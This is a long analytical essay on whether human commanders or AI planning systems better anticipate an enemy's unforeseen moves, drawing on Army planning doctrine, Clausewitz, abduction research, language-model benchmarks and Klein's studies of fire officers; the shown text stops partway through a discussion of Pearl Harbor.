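# Human judgement and machine planning in combat: can AI anticipate an opponent's unexpected moves?

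## What counts as an unanticipated move, and how do staffs and machines plan for an enemy?

Military planning means deciding how a force will carry out a mission against an opponent who is also planning. Staffs of specialist officers have done most of this work since the nineteenth century, and software now does part of it. A course of action is one candidate plan for a mission, stating who does what, where, when and with which means. A machine planner is software that produces or ranks courses of action. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes several countries and defence companies developing systems that draft plans automatically, though secrecy makes it hard to judge how mature those systems are.

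Every military plan assumes a set of moves the enemy might make, and the enemy may make one outside that set. Some theorists, many of them readers of the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, hold that a human commander can reason beyond any such set but a machine cannot. Testing that claim requires defining fairly precisely what it means for a move to be missing from the set, and identifying where the set is kept in a headquarters or a program.

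### How a staff builds a plan

The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) sets out a seven-step planning procedure. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, tests each one against the enemy and compares the results. The commander then chooses one, and the staff writes the order.

Much of the risk enters during mission analysis, when the staff fills gaps in its knowledge with planning assumptions. A planning assumption is an unproven claim that must be true for the plan to work. The Army asks that an assumption be likely to hold and that planning be unable to continue without it. As long as it passes both tests, leaders treat it as a fact. In one example from the guide, a division commander assumes that a battalion from the United States will be available in 30 days. This depends on smaller assumptions about loading time, working ports, weather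 and enemy interference, which the commander may never have stated. The Army considers an unstated assumption often more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong. That seems right, since nobody checks an unstated assumption or prepares a branch (a fallback plan) for its failure. According to Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, planners leave even stated assumptions out of the order that units carry out. The assumptions are recorded in the operation plan, but by the time of the order they have become risks.

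A war plan can depend heavily on one assumption. Military Strategy Magazine recounts that General Tommy Franks planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq assuming that the Iraqi government would stay in place once Saddam Hussein was gone. His predecessor, Anthony Zinni, had assumed that it would collapse and wanted 380,000 American troops to provide security and services. Franks invaded with a much smaller force.

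The intelligence section works out what the enemy could do. The U.S. Army's *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019) prescribes the procedure. Analysts use the enemy's doctrine, training and past habits to draw a template of how the enemy prefers to fight, then adjust it to the actual terrain and weather. The result is an opponent model, a representation of what the other side wants, believes and is likely to do. From this model, analysts list the enemy's courses of action and rank them from most to least likely. The list is the enemy's half of the staff's action set, the moves that a model allows each side to make.

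The Army asks for the "full set" of enemy options but concedes in the same chapter that nobody can predict which one the enemy will choose and that time will run short. It therefore requires at least the most likely and the most dangerous enemy courses of action. Each option must also be feasible, acceptable and suitable, among other criteria, though an option that looks unacceptable to an American analyst may look acceptable to the enemy. The Army knows that such filters can remove real possibilities. It cautions analysts that standard military vocabulary can bias their view of irregular fighters, and it gives rioting students during an evacuation as an example of a threat that a list of conventional forces would omit.

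Officers then wargame the plan by talking or playing through one side's action, the other side's reaction and the first side's counteraction. The U.S. Army allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes each for setting up the starting position and playing the opening turn, and 30 minutes for every further turn. Testing one friendly plan against one enemy plan over three turns therefore takes two to two and a half hours, and for a battalion covers 12 to 18 hours of fighting. Testing three friendly plans against four enemy plans would take at least 24 hours of staff time. Few headquarters have that much time, which is much of the reason machine planners appeal.

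The staff uses the wargame to draw up decision points, such as committing the reserve if the enemy crosses a certain line while the leading battalion is down to 60 percent of its combat power. These are responses to events that somebody foresaw, but the Army judges a plan by whether it helps the force act effectively when something unforeseen happens.

### Three surprises at a river crossing

The U.S. Army illustrates its method with a case from Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, a story of the Boer War. A British lieutenant with 50 men has to hold the only river crossing in the area that wheeled traffic can use. The Army's example takes the Boer side, with an intelligence officer briefing his commander on what the lieutenant might do, in order of probability. The lieutenant may leave the crossing undefended until the next day, because he is inexperienced and expects nobody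 sooner. He may dig in at a small enclosure just beyond it, or put a trench across the road. He may fortify the village that overlooks it. Or he may occupy the riverbed, with only a small outpost in the village. That would go against all British doctrine, but the officer keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. The officer asks for scouts to check the riverbed and the village.

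If the lieutenant does occupy the riverbed, the Boers may be surprised because they thought another move more likely. But the move is on their list, scouts are on their way to the spot, and the commander can hedge against it with few resources. If he suffers for it, either the ranking was wrong or he didn't take the moves ranked lowest seriously enough.

Or suppose that the lieutenant puts his men in the riverbed, lights cooking fires in the village and lets a few soldiers show themselves there. The Boer scouts report that the British hold the village. This deception is harder to deal with because the enemy is choosing the evidence. But the Boers are still considering the riverbed as a possibility, and better evidence can correct their mistake, such as a patrol that enters the village and finds it nearly empty. Under Army doctrine, analysts should prepare for such tricks by asking how the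 enemy might present an ambiguous picture to achieve surprise.

Now suppose that the lieutenant leaves the crossing at night, leads all 50 men over the river and drives off the Boers' horses, which are several miles away. No option on the list resembles this, because they all depend on the unstated assumption that a force ordered to hold a crossing will deal with its enemy there. The raid is an unanticipated move in the strict sense, an action by the opponent that was missing from the planner's action set.

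The raid is a different sort of problem because it is not among the options the Boer officer considers, and an example with invented probabilities shows the effect. Suppose he gives 40 percent to an undefended crossing, 30 to the enclosure or the trench, 20 to the village and 10 to the riverbed. His scouts, who would overlook a garrison one time in ten, search everywhere and find nobody. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies each figure by how likely the scouts' report would be if that option were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. The undefended crossing gets 0.4 × 1, or 0.4, and the other options together get 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. The probability that the lieutenant has left the crossing open for the night therefore rises from 40 percent to 87 percent (0.4 divided by 0.46). The scouts did their job and the officer reasoned correctly, but his commander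 is now more confident that the way is clear, even though the British are approaching his horses.

Bayes' rule can raise any nonzero probability, however small, but it cannot raise the probability of a possibility that was left out of the calculation. Not having a possibility in mind at all is called unawareness, which is different from thinking it improbable. More scouts would not have helped much, because the U.S. Army procedure derives reconnaissance tasks from the listed courses of action, and nobody on the Boer side had a reason to watch the horses. The officer could have reserved five percent for "something else", which would have left him with some doubt. But he could hardly have said how likely an empty riverbed was under "something else", or told the sentries what to guard.

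Planning for an unlikely move requires weighing its probability better, and planning for a concealed move requires gathering better evidence. In principle, people and machines can do both. Only an unanticipated move raises the question of whether a planner can think of moves that are not already on its list.

Whether a move was unanticipated depends on whose list of possibilities is used and when it was written. Franks's plan omitted the collapse of the Iraqi state, but Zinni's was based on it, so the American military as a whole can hardly claim it was unaware of the possibility. The level of detail also matters. The entry "the enemy can attack" in some sense covers a raid on the horses, but a fair test is whether it would have led anyone to prepare for one. Historians seldom have the original list, and without it, it is hard to tell a possibility the staff considered and dismissed from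 one nobody thought of.

### Small worlds and large worlds

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described the boundary that the lieutenant crossed. He distinguished small worlds, in which a person can list every relevant state of affairs and the result of each act in each state, from large worlds, in which this is impossible. In a small world, it makes sense to plan ahead. The decision-maker multiplies the value of each result by the probability of the state that produces it, adds up the products for each act and picks the act with the highest total. In a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation arises. Savage built his theory for small worlds and thought it absurd to apply it to everything.

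Chess is a small world because its rules determine which moves are possible, whereas war is a large world with no such fixed set. To compare four enemy options, a staff has to simplify the large world into a small one, just as a programmer does. Officers have sometimes written as though a diligent commander could avoid this. In the traditional commander's estimate, as NDU Press (2018) describes it, the commander should consider every relevant factor. The dispute is about what happens when the simplification turns out to be wrong.

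### Where the list sits in a machine planner

Park and colleagues sort military decision-support systems into rule-based programs, end-to-end models that learn to turn raw data directly into outputs, and a broader group of AI-based methods that includes language models. Sorting machine planners by how they arrive at a plan is more useful for studying the enemy moves they miss.

One family of programs searches through a simulation with a map, units, and rules for movement and combat. A component called a move generator lists what each side may do in any position. The program plays out moves, replies and further replies, scores the resulting positions, and picks the plan that does best when the enemy answers well. A staff does the same in a wargame, but more slowly. The number of lines of play grows quickly, and with ten options at every turn, looking six moves ahead means a million of them.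 Designers therefore merge and discard options, which can remove a move from the search. In this family, the rules contain both the action set and the assumptions. If the rules always keep simulated horses with their riders, the search cannot find a raid on the horses, however long it runs.

However, the rules usually list small actions rather than whole plans. If they let units march at night and horses change hands, the search may produce the raid even though no programmer imagined it. A human staff that lists whole courses of action can consider the raid only if someone thinks of it, so the machine can have an advantage here.

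A second family uses a learned policy, a function that maps each situation to an action. Developers often train such a policy by self-play, in which the system repeatedly plays against copies of itself and is adjusted to make the choices that led to wins more frequent. The rules of the simulation still limit what can happen, but within those limits the policy's assumptions about the enemy come from its training experience. For example, if early copies that abandoned the crossing mostly lost, later copies would stop abandoning it, and the finished policy would have had almost no practice against a night raid that the rules allow. It would still produce an action when the raid came, but that action might not show how little practice the policy had had.

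Language models are the remaining family. Developers train them to predict text, and an officer can then ask one in plain words what the enemy might do. A language model has no move generator and can output anything that words can describe, so in one sense no move is missing. The moves it produces depend on the wording of the request and on associations learned from text, in which river crossings probably appear mostly as places to defend or to force. Its assumptions are also contained in the request and those associations, largely unstated, and no rulebook checks whether a proposed raid is physically possible. In practice, its action set is the list of moves it has produced for the request at hand, and asking again may lengthen that list. Trials with military staffs have begun to test how good such lists are.

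Designers can also combine these methods. Park and colleagues propose a language model to interpret the operational plan, alongside wargaming models suited to each level of command. The most limited model in such a combination restricts which moves the whole system can consider. For example, if the language model describes a raid that the wargame cannot represent, the wargame will leave it out.

Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution when it differs in kind from the data or conditions on which developers built or trained a learned system. Such situations only partly overlap with unanticipated moves. A flood at the crossing could put a planner out of distribution without the enemy doing anything. The night raid might be unanticipated without being out-of-distribution, since every sighting of a few dozen men walking at an ordinary pace over ordinary ground could look like thousands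 of others in the training data, and only their purpose would be new.

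## Why do some theorists say that commanders can reason outside any model?

The idea that a commander can think of moves no model contains goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* appeared in 1832. Many of the military writers who now doubt machine planners cite him, but their arguments differ, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

### Talent outside the rules

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) opens with a passage in which Clausewitz denies that anyone can build a model of the art of war for a commander to rely on. He was arguing against theorists who wanted to reduce war to a system of rules, in some cases to geometry. Clausewitz held that a commander sooner or later has to use his innate talent, which puts him in conflict with the model because "talent and genius operate outside the rules".

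The reason is friction, Clausewitz's word for the small mishaps that separate real war from war on paper. *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled, Command and Control* (2021) quotes Clausewitz in translation: "Everything is very simple in war, but the simplest thing is difficult." His example is a traveller who decides late in the day to go two stages further, which should take four or five hours on a good road with fresh horses. But the next station has no fresh horses, the country turns hilly, the road gets worse and night falls, and in the end he is glad to find any bed. Each of these mishaps is ordinary, but he could not have predicted which ones he would meet.

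Some commanders cope because they have what Clausewitz calls *coup d'œil* (French for a glance), the ability to see at once a truth that most people would miss or reach only after long study. He pairs it with determination, the courage to act on that insight while reports still conflict.

The argument is that war keeps producing situations no rulebook covers, and that some commanders still act well in them, so they must be drawing on something else. This is hard to dispute, but the rules Clausewitz had in mind were maxims that an author could print and an officer could memorise. A learned policy contains no such maxims either. Its behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted in training, which nobody could write out as advice.

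Clausewitz also says, in the same part of the book, that what genius does is the best rule, and that theory should show how and why. If theory can explain a brilliant move afterwards, a model could in principle then include it. But Clausewitz credits the ability to find such a move beforehand to rare individuals, so his claim does not extend to every division staff.

Friction is also mostly a different problem from the enemy's unanticipated moves. Programmers can put late battalions and broken radios into a simulation as random events. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an experiment with language models in simulated nuclear crises, in which accidental escalation occurred in 86 percent of matches. Such events give a planner practice with mishaps that a programmer thought of, but the enemy may do something the programmer didn't think of.

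### The abduction argument

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) recast this tradition as an argument about kinds of inference. Deduction works out what must be true if the premises are true. Induction infers a pattern from observed cases. A Boer officer uses induction when he reasons that British garrisons have always stayed close to the crossings they guard, so this one will too. Abduction forms a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling observation.

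*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, traces the idea to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In Peirce's version, we observe something surprising, see that a certain hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so have some reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. He thought no other kind of inference introduces new ideas.

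The raid on the horses shows why this might matter. Suppose the Boer scouts find the crossing empty, as before, but also find fresh tracks of about 50 men leading into the river. No option on the officer's list explains the tracks. He would expect such tracks if the lieutenant had gone after the horses, so he has reason to suspect a raid and to send a rider to warn the sentries. He could not have got that idea from Bayes' rule, which adds no new hypotheses.

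Hunter and Bowen's argument then runs as follows:

1. Command in war demands abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Neither kind of inference can substitute for the other.
4. Therefore machine learning will be of limited use in command, both tactical and strategic, and more data or computing power will not change that.

These theorists trace the argument to Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. Larson writes that people guess "out of a background of effectively infinite possibilities" (quoted in TechTalks' *Abductive inference*). Shaheer Ahmad repeated the argument in April 2026 in The Forge, an Australian defence department website, and added that the past is a poor guide to war because war is a duel between two political wills. Outside the military, Felin and Holweg's *Theory Is All You Need* (2024) draws a similar distinction between AI, which predicts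 from data, and people, who reason from causal theories.

As a matter of logic, induction seems unable to replace abduction. For example, someone who only generalizes from garrisons that stayed put will not arrive at the idea that one might launch a raid, however many cases they have seen.

Abduction starts from something puzzling, but a good surprise may leave nothing puzzling to explain, so the premise about war needs a qualification. If the raiders had waded upstream and left no tracks, the officer's favourite hypothesis, that the British had left the crossing open for the night, would have explained everything his scouts saw. To anticipate the raid, he would have had to imagine it without any evidence, perhaps by asking what he would do in the lieutenant's place. Abduction can help a commander notice a surprise that is already under way, but anticipating one before it leaves any trace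 takes something closer to imagination. Hunter and Bowen's argument would need a further premise to show that machines lack this.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that machine learning is inductive. The premise fairly describes how developers build these systems, because they adjust a model until it predicts data well, which is induction in a broad sense. But it does not follow that the finished model can only extend old patterns. People also learn to guess from experience, and nobody concludes that their guesses are induction. The premise also does not cover search programs, which work from given rules and need no data on past raids.

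The premise is also dated. The journal received Hunter and Bowen's article on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The final version, which the journal accepted the following July, cites research on generative models but predates reasoning models. These are language models that write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and in those steps they can propose a hypothesis, check it and drop it.

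A defender of the argument can reply that this only looks like abduction, because the model is still predicting words. That may be right, but if abduction means a particular inner process, the argument works only if war requires that process. This is doubtful, because a correct guess about the horses is equally useful to the commander whoever or whatever produced it. If abduction instead means the ability to produce good explanations, researchers can measure it, and several groups have.

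### How well do language models explain puzzling evidence?

One early test gave a program the beginning and end of a short everyday story and asked it to choose which of two sentences better explained what happened in between. According to *Abductive Computational Systems* (2025), the language model that the test's designers trained got 68.9 percent right, while people got 91.4 percent. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) ran eight recent models on 50 items from the same collection, and the four strongest scored between 88 and 94 percent. The strongest models have closed or nearly closed the gap with people on this task, although the stories have been public since 2020 and some may have been in the models' training data.

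However, generating explanations is the more relevant half of abduction here, because an unanticipated move is not on any list to choose from. When Salimi and colleagues had the models write their own explanations, the scores fell. Qwen-3.5-27B chose correctly 92 percent of the time but wrote an acceptable explanation 53 percent of the time. When the models had to name the diagnosis in a clinical case, the best score was 66 percent and the average was 38 percent.

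These lower figures probably understate the models' ability somewhat. Another language model marked the free-form answers by comparing each explanation with a reference answer, so a sound explanation that the test's designers had not expected could count as wrong. This is a weakness in a test of whether a system can come up with something new.

A military staff might worry more about how the models handled evidence that arrived in stages. In one task, the models had to identify the hacking group behind a series of attacks, usually receiving four clues at a time and naming a suspect after each batch. Salimi and colleagues found that the models rarely revised their first hypothesis. A planner that did the same might keep reporting a crossing as undefended after the tracks turned up. But the researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or set it to the minimum where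 they could not switch it off, so we can infer little from the result about systems that reason at length before they answer.

Some evidence also counts against the claim that more computing will not help. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scored sets of hypotheses on whether they fitted the observations, made meaningful predictions about new cases and differed from one another. Models trained on those scores, without reference answers, improved in all three respects and did better on other tests of abduction. The method works only where a hypothesis can be written as a short program, which is very different from guessing what an enemy general intends.

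Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, apply the abduction argument to a military exercise. On 1 July 2025, U.S. Army strategists in training drafted policy for a crisis that began with a Chinese cyberattack, with help from Donovan, a system that ran the language model GPT-4o. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students left it out of their proposals, and Donovan's output never mentioned it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that machines cannot perform abduction.

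One exercise with one model cannot show that, and they themselves call their evidence anecdotal. Taiwan is also an odd example of something without precedent, since the model's public training text must have included many discussions of it in relation to China and the United States. Both the machine and the people left out a familiar consideration. The lead facilitator said that students had stopped addressing Taiwan once it was no longer popular in the news, which suggests that their ideas also depended on what they had recently read.

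### Does undecidability favour people?

Hunter and Bowen also argue from the theory of computation. In a note on Payne's book *I, Warbot* (2021), they complain that he mentions proofs by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing without engaging with undecidability, which they consider the biggest hurdle. A problem is undecidable if no single procedure gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. Turing's classic example is whether a given computer program will ever stop running.

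Some theorists cite a proof by Alex Churchill and colleagues about the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. Players can arrange the cards so that the course of play imitates any computer program, so a method for predicting the winner of every such game would also solve Turing's halting problem, which no computer can do. Applied to command, the argument would be that if no computer can always predict the winner of a card game with printed rules, none can work out the right decision in war, which is less orderly.

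The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show that commanders can do anything machines can't. It rules out a method that is right about every position, and commanders don't have one either. The case for commanders also requires human minds to settle questions that no program can, and good intuition in battle is no evidence of that. People play *Magic* well without this ability by settling for good moves in the positions that actually come up, and a program can do the same.

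The proof also depends on a game that can run without limit. A simulated battle with a fixed number of units, turns and options is finite, so a large enough computer could in principle work through it. In practice there are far too many combinations, but a staff that needs 30 minutes to play out one turn would get through even fewer of them than a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that machines cannot match human intelligence because nobody can model the brain perfectly. In a related reply, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* argues that they have shown only that present mathematical techniques cannot produce a perfect model in practice, and that an imperfect one may be good enough.

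### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

Goldfarb, an economist, and Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that human commanders are important without discussing kinds of logic. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) argue that AI will make people more important in war. They reason that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, and that when a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Organisations use prediction with data and judgement, and both are scarce in war because information in combat is unreliable and goals are hard to agree on. Goldfarb and Lindsay add that wars fought with AI will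 probably bring more uncertainty, organisational friction and controversy.

They sort military tasks by these two scarce ingredients:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

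Much of this seems right. Somebody has to decide whether holding the crossing is worth losing the horses, and no amount of data will settle that. But thinking of the raid is part of prediction, or of the earlier step of choosing what to predict, rather than judgement in their sense. Their argument could therefore be entirely correct and still leave open whether a person or a program would be more likely to think of the raid.

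Goldfarb and Lindsay use "advantage" to mean comparative advantage. In economics, someone has a comparative advantage in the task where they are furthest ahead or least far behind. A staff could be worse than a program at both logistics and strategy and still have a comparative advantage in strategy. The table is therefore not evidence that people do strategy well, and sparse data hampers people as well as machines.

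Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if a program becomes good at solving a given problem, a clever adversary will try to change the problem. Better machine planners would then give opponents more reason to look for moves that the planners leave out. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect adversaries to attack human judgement through disinformation and subversion, so relying on people creates a weakness too.

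James Johnson is more pessimistic about machines than Goldfarb and Lindsay. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) discusses the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that many officers use to describe command. In a summary for CSIS, a Washington research institute, he says that AI cannot reliably or safely even complement human understanding of the strategic environment. Goldfarb and Lindsay also end by stressing the importance of people, but they put intelligence and planning among the tasks that people and machines should share.

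### Surprises that no forecaster can remove

Joel Brenner, a former head of U.S. counterintelligence policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) that AI could not end strategic surprise. He makes the case more briefly in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026).

Brenner first points to missing data. Countries such as North Korea are hard to spy on, secrecy rules limit information sharing within the U.S. government, and adversaries plant false information. The data that developers do have describes the past, and synthetic data (artificial examples generated to resemble real ones) imitates it. The future is also contingent, meaning that the same present can lead to several outcomes. Unlike the weather, opponents react to preparations, so a government that sees its enemy preparing for one attack can launch another. Brenner concludes that AI will improve short-term forecasts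 but cannot remove surprise, and that nobody should rely on it for judgement.

The conclusion about surprise follows, but it applies to human forecasters too, because analysts also lack data, know only the past and face opponents who react. Brenner's own example of the danger of relying on history is a human mistake. In 1962 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner concedes that human minds can be closed, citing Israel's intelligence chief in 1973 and the American officers who refused to wargame an attack on Pearl Harbor. He thinks AI cannot cure such failings, and a leader who dismisses warnings from analysts can certainly dismiss one from a program. But this is a reason to expect surprises whether people or machines do the forecasting, and it does little to show that people would be surprised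 less often than machines.

Brenner's argument does not really depend on that comparison. He warns officials against imagining that a machine has solved the problem, and he expects even a machine with human-level abilities to have its own quirks and biases. He also says that people will not want machines alone to make the most consequential decisions. This objection is about who should be responsible for a decision, and it would still matter if machines turned out to forecast better than people.

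### The case for machine strategy

Hill, who holds a chair at the U.S. Army War College, and Blair, a serving Army officer, argue in *Alien Oracles* (2025) that advanced AI will have "strategic acuity", meaning judgement so creative and effective that it far surpasses human ability in certain complex domains. Their reasons are that machines can find faint patterns in far more data than people can take in, and can discover strategies through self-play, without human instruction or precedent. They add that the more original such a strategy is, the harder a commander will find it to understand.

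Commanders may soon have to decide whether to trust a program's plan, and some theorists compare their position to General William Sherman's in 1863. Ulysses S. Grant planned to abandon his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack Vicksburg from the rear. Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

Hill and Blair's evidence of machine creativity comes mainly from games. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later judged decisive. This counts against the view that a learned system can only repeat what people have done before. But Go has fixed rules, and the move was legal, so it was always possible. Finding an unlikely move within the rules is weak evidence that a machine could find one the rules don't include. Wilcox and Metcalf also point out that self-play in a military simulation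 inherits any flaws in the data behind the simulation.

The Vicksburg example supports the other side at least as well, because Grant was a person. It is also selective. Commanders have made many plans that looked reckless, and writers seldom cite the ones that turned out to be reckless.

Hill and Blair do not want commanders to trust such plans blindly. They borrow a safeguard from artillery, where a mission proceeds only when independent calculations of the firing data match. Several separately developed AI systems would analyse the same problem. Agreement would count in favour of a plan, and a human would step in if the systems disagreed. This should catch many errors, but not a move that every system omits, and systems trained on similar text or in similar simulations might well omit the same moves. Brenner, by contrast, thinks that consensus among competing AI systems would make surprise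 more likely. He is probably right about unanticipated moves, unless the systems differ a great deal in what they omit.

Hunter and Bowen set out to refute optimists who wrote before language models became widely available, including Payne, in *I, Warbot*, and Keith Dear, in a 2019 article on AI and decision-making. These optimists expected AI to assist with command decisions or to make them. According to Hunter and Bowen, they based part of their case on machine victories in board games and over a human pilot in a simulated dogfight. Adam Aycock and William Glenney replied that "AlphaGo ain't warfare, and it ain't strategy". Payne was at least aware of this difficulty, since he also describes war as unbounded.

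Speed is a better reason than winning games to take the optimists seriously. A staff on a deadline may have time to test its plan against two enemy options, while a program can test it against thousands without tiring. Many of those options will be silly, and the program may still omit the one that matters. But officers may leave an enemy move off their list only because they ran out of time, and a faster planner would help in those cases even if it had nothing like genius.

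### Impossible for machines, or only difficult?

People in this dispute often confuse three claims: that machines cannot anticipate an unlisted move even in principle, that current machines do it badly, and that human commanders do it well. The first claim implies the second, but current machines could do it badly even if it is possible in principle. Neither claim shows that commanders do it well, since they could be just as bad at it.

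The claim of impossibility is the most ambitious and the easiest to refute. One clear case of a program proposing a workable enemy move that its developers and users had not thought of would refute it, whereas a failed exercise proves very little. Hunter and Bowen make a claim of this kind about machine learning. Their conclusion depends on the inductive premise, which fits language models poorly, and on undecidability, which also limits people.

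Testing can show whether current machines do it badly, and the answer can change with each generation of models. GPT-4o did not mention Taiwan in July 2025, but that is evidence only about GPT-4o. The tests of abduction suggest that recent models are good at choosing between explanations and less good at producing them, but those tests use short stories, clinical cases and puzzles, with no opponent trying to mislead the model.

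These writers give the least support to the claim about people. Clausewitz attributed the ability only to exceptional people, Goldfarb and Lindsay argue only for a comparative advantage, and most of Brenner's examples show people failing. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence of how commanders have responded when an enemy did something they had not considered. Even if people are better at this than machines, a staff could still benefit from a machine planner that misses most unanticipated moves, provided it catches some that the staff would have missed.

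## How well do human commanders cope when their own assumptions fail?

In 1985 the U.S. Army was developing software to help staffs make decisions, and it paid the psychologist Gary Klein and his company to find out how people decide when they have only seconds. Klein studied fire chiefs, who make quick decisions with lives at stake and have usually done so for many years. His findings are among the best evidence of what Clausewitz's *coup d'œil* might consist of.

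### How experienced commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Across these incidents, the interviewers identified 156 moments at which the officer could have done something different, and asked what else the officer had considered. At 127 of them, the officer had recognised a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works in it, without considering anything else. The researchers had expected officers to compare two options at a time, but many officers insisted that they never made decisions.

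Klein called his explanation the recognition-primed decision model. It has four steps:

1. **Recognise.** The commander sees the situation as typical of a kind met before, and so knows which cues matter, what should happen next and what people usually do.
2. **Simulate.** If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action and looks for places where it would go wrong.
3. **Adjust.** The commander repairs the plan, or drops it and tries the next one that comes to mind.
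4. **Act.** The commander carries out the first plan that seems workable, without looking for the best one.

One of the incidents shows all four. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, barely conscious, across the supports of a sign. The commander first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front and she was lying face down. A rescue strap had the same drawback. He then thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind, and ordered it within a minute of arriving. But the belt was made to fit over a heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realised only later that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

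This method is nearly the reverse of the Army's own planning procedure. It is fast because experience supplies a good first option, so the important case here is when it doesn't supply any.

Commanders sometimes notice that something is wrong without knowing what. One fire officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the source of the fire. The water did less than it should have, and the house was oddly hot and quiet. He couldn't explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He never thought of that explanation, so this wasn't abduction. He knew only that his picture of the fire was wrong, which was enough because leaving the house was easy and safe. A general who has the same feeling about an enemy seldom has such a response.

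Commanders who notice that their assumptions have failed may still not know what to do. At an oil pumping station, a storage tank ruptured and burned with flames more than 50 feet high. The chiefs of the local fire companies had never seen anything like it and, as Klein and colleagues put it, were "reduced to the level of novices". They argued for two days and set aside the third for planning. They took a week to contain the fire, and succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

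Klein and colleagues compare recognition with *coup d'œil*. If they are right, *coup d'œil* is much less like reasoning outside any model than Clausewitz's readers suppose. Remembered fires are an unwritten model, and a commander who matches situations to them resembles a learned policy more than a theorist. Officers did invent options at 11 of the 156 decision points, but Klein's model explains little about how they did so.

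The study has limits that Klein and colleagues mostly acknowledge. It relied on officers' memories, the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives, and nobody rated the quality of the decisions. The officers were also fighting fires, so they had no opponent trying to mislead them.

### When can a commander trust intuition?

Klein admired experts, whereas the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting their mistakes. They spent several years exploring their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen next, and the person needs long practice in it with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is poor evidence that an intuition is sound, because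 a mistaken one feels the same.

Kahneman and Klein group warfare with poker, as uncertain but regular enough for better moves to improve the odds. They put long-term political forecasting at the other extreme, and note that experts at it did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They also cite a review that lists intelligence analysts among the professionals whose experience has not made them good judges.

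The comparison with poker seems too generous to senior commanders. A poker player plays thousands of hands with the same 52 cards and soon learns who won each one. A platoon leader in a long war, or at a good training centre, may get something like that practice. A general may command a large force in only one war, and the results are hard to interpret. If an enemy division stays in the wrong place, the general's deception may have worked, or the division may have run out of fuel. The enemy can also manipulate the cues the general relies on.

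Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals are expert in only some parts of their job. A general may be excellent at sensing that an attack is about to stall but no better than anyone else at guessing what a foreign government will dare to do. Planning assumptions often concern questions like the second.

A machine would not necessarily do better. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology. Formulas predicted more accurately than experts in 63 of them, about equally well in 65 and less accurately in 8. Formulas do well when cues are weak because they use the cues consistently. But they need a body of similar past cases and stable conditions, and both are likely to be missing when an enemy makes an unanticipated move.

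### Four attacks that somebody had thought of

Anticipating a surprise and recovering from one are different abilities, and the famous intelligence failures test only the first.

Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, American commanders expected Japan to strike in South-East Asia, and the army commander in Hawaii worried mainly about sabotage. Yet in March of that year, two senior air officers in Hawaii had written that the most likely and most dangerous attack on the island was an air raid, probably from carriers. In the autumn, codebreakers read a request from Tokyo for the positions of ships in the harbour. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that such signals stand out only afterwards. At the time they were mixed with many irrelevant or misleading reports, which she called noise, and Tokyo was asking about other ports as well.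 In a foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

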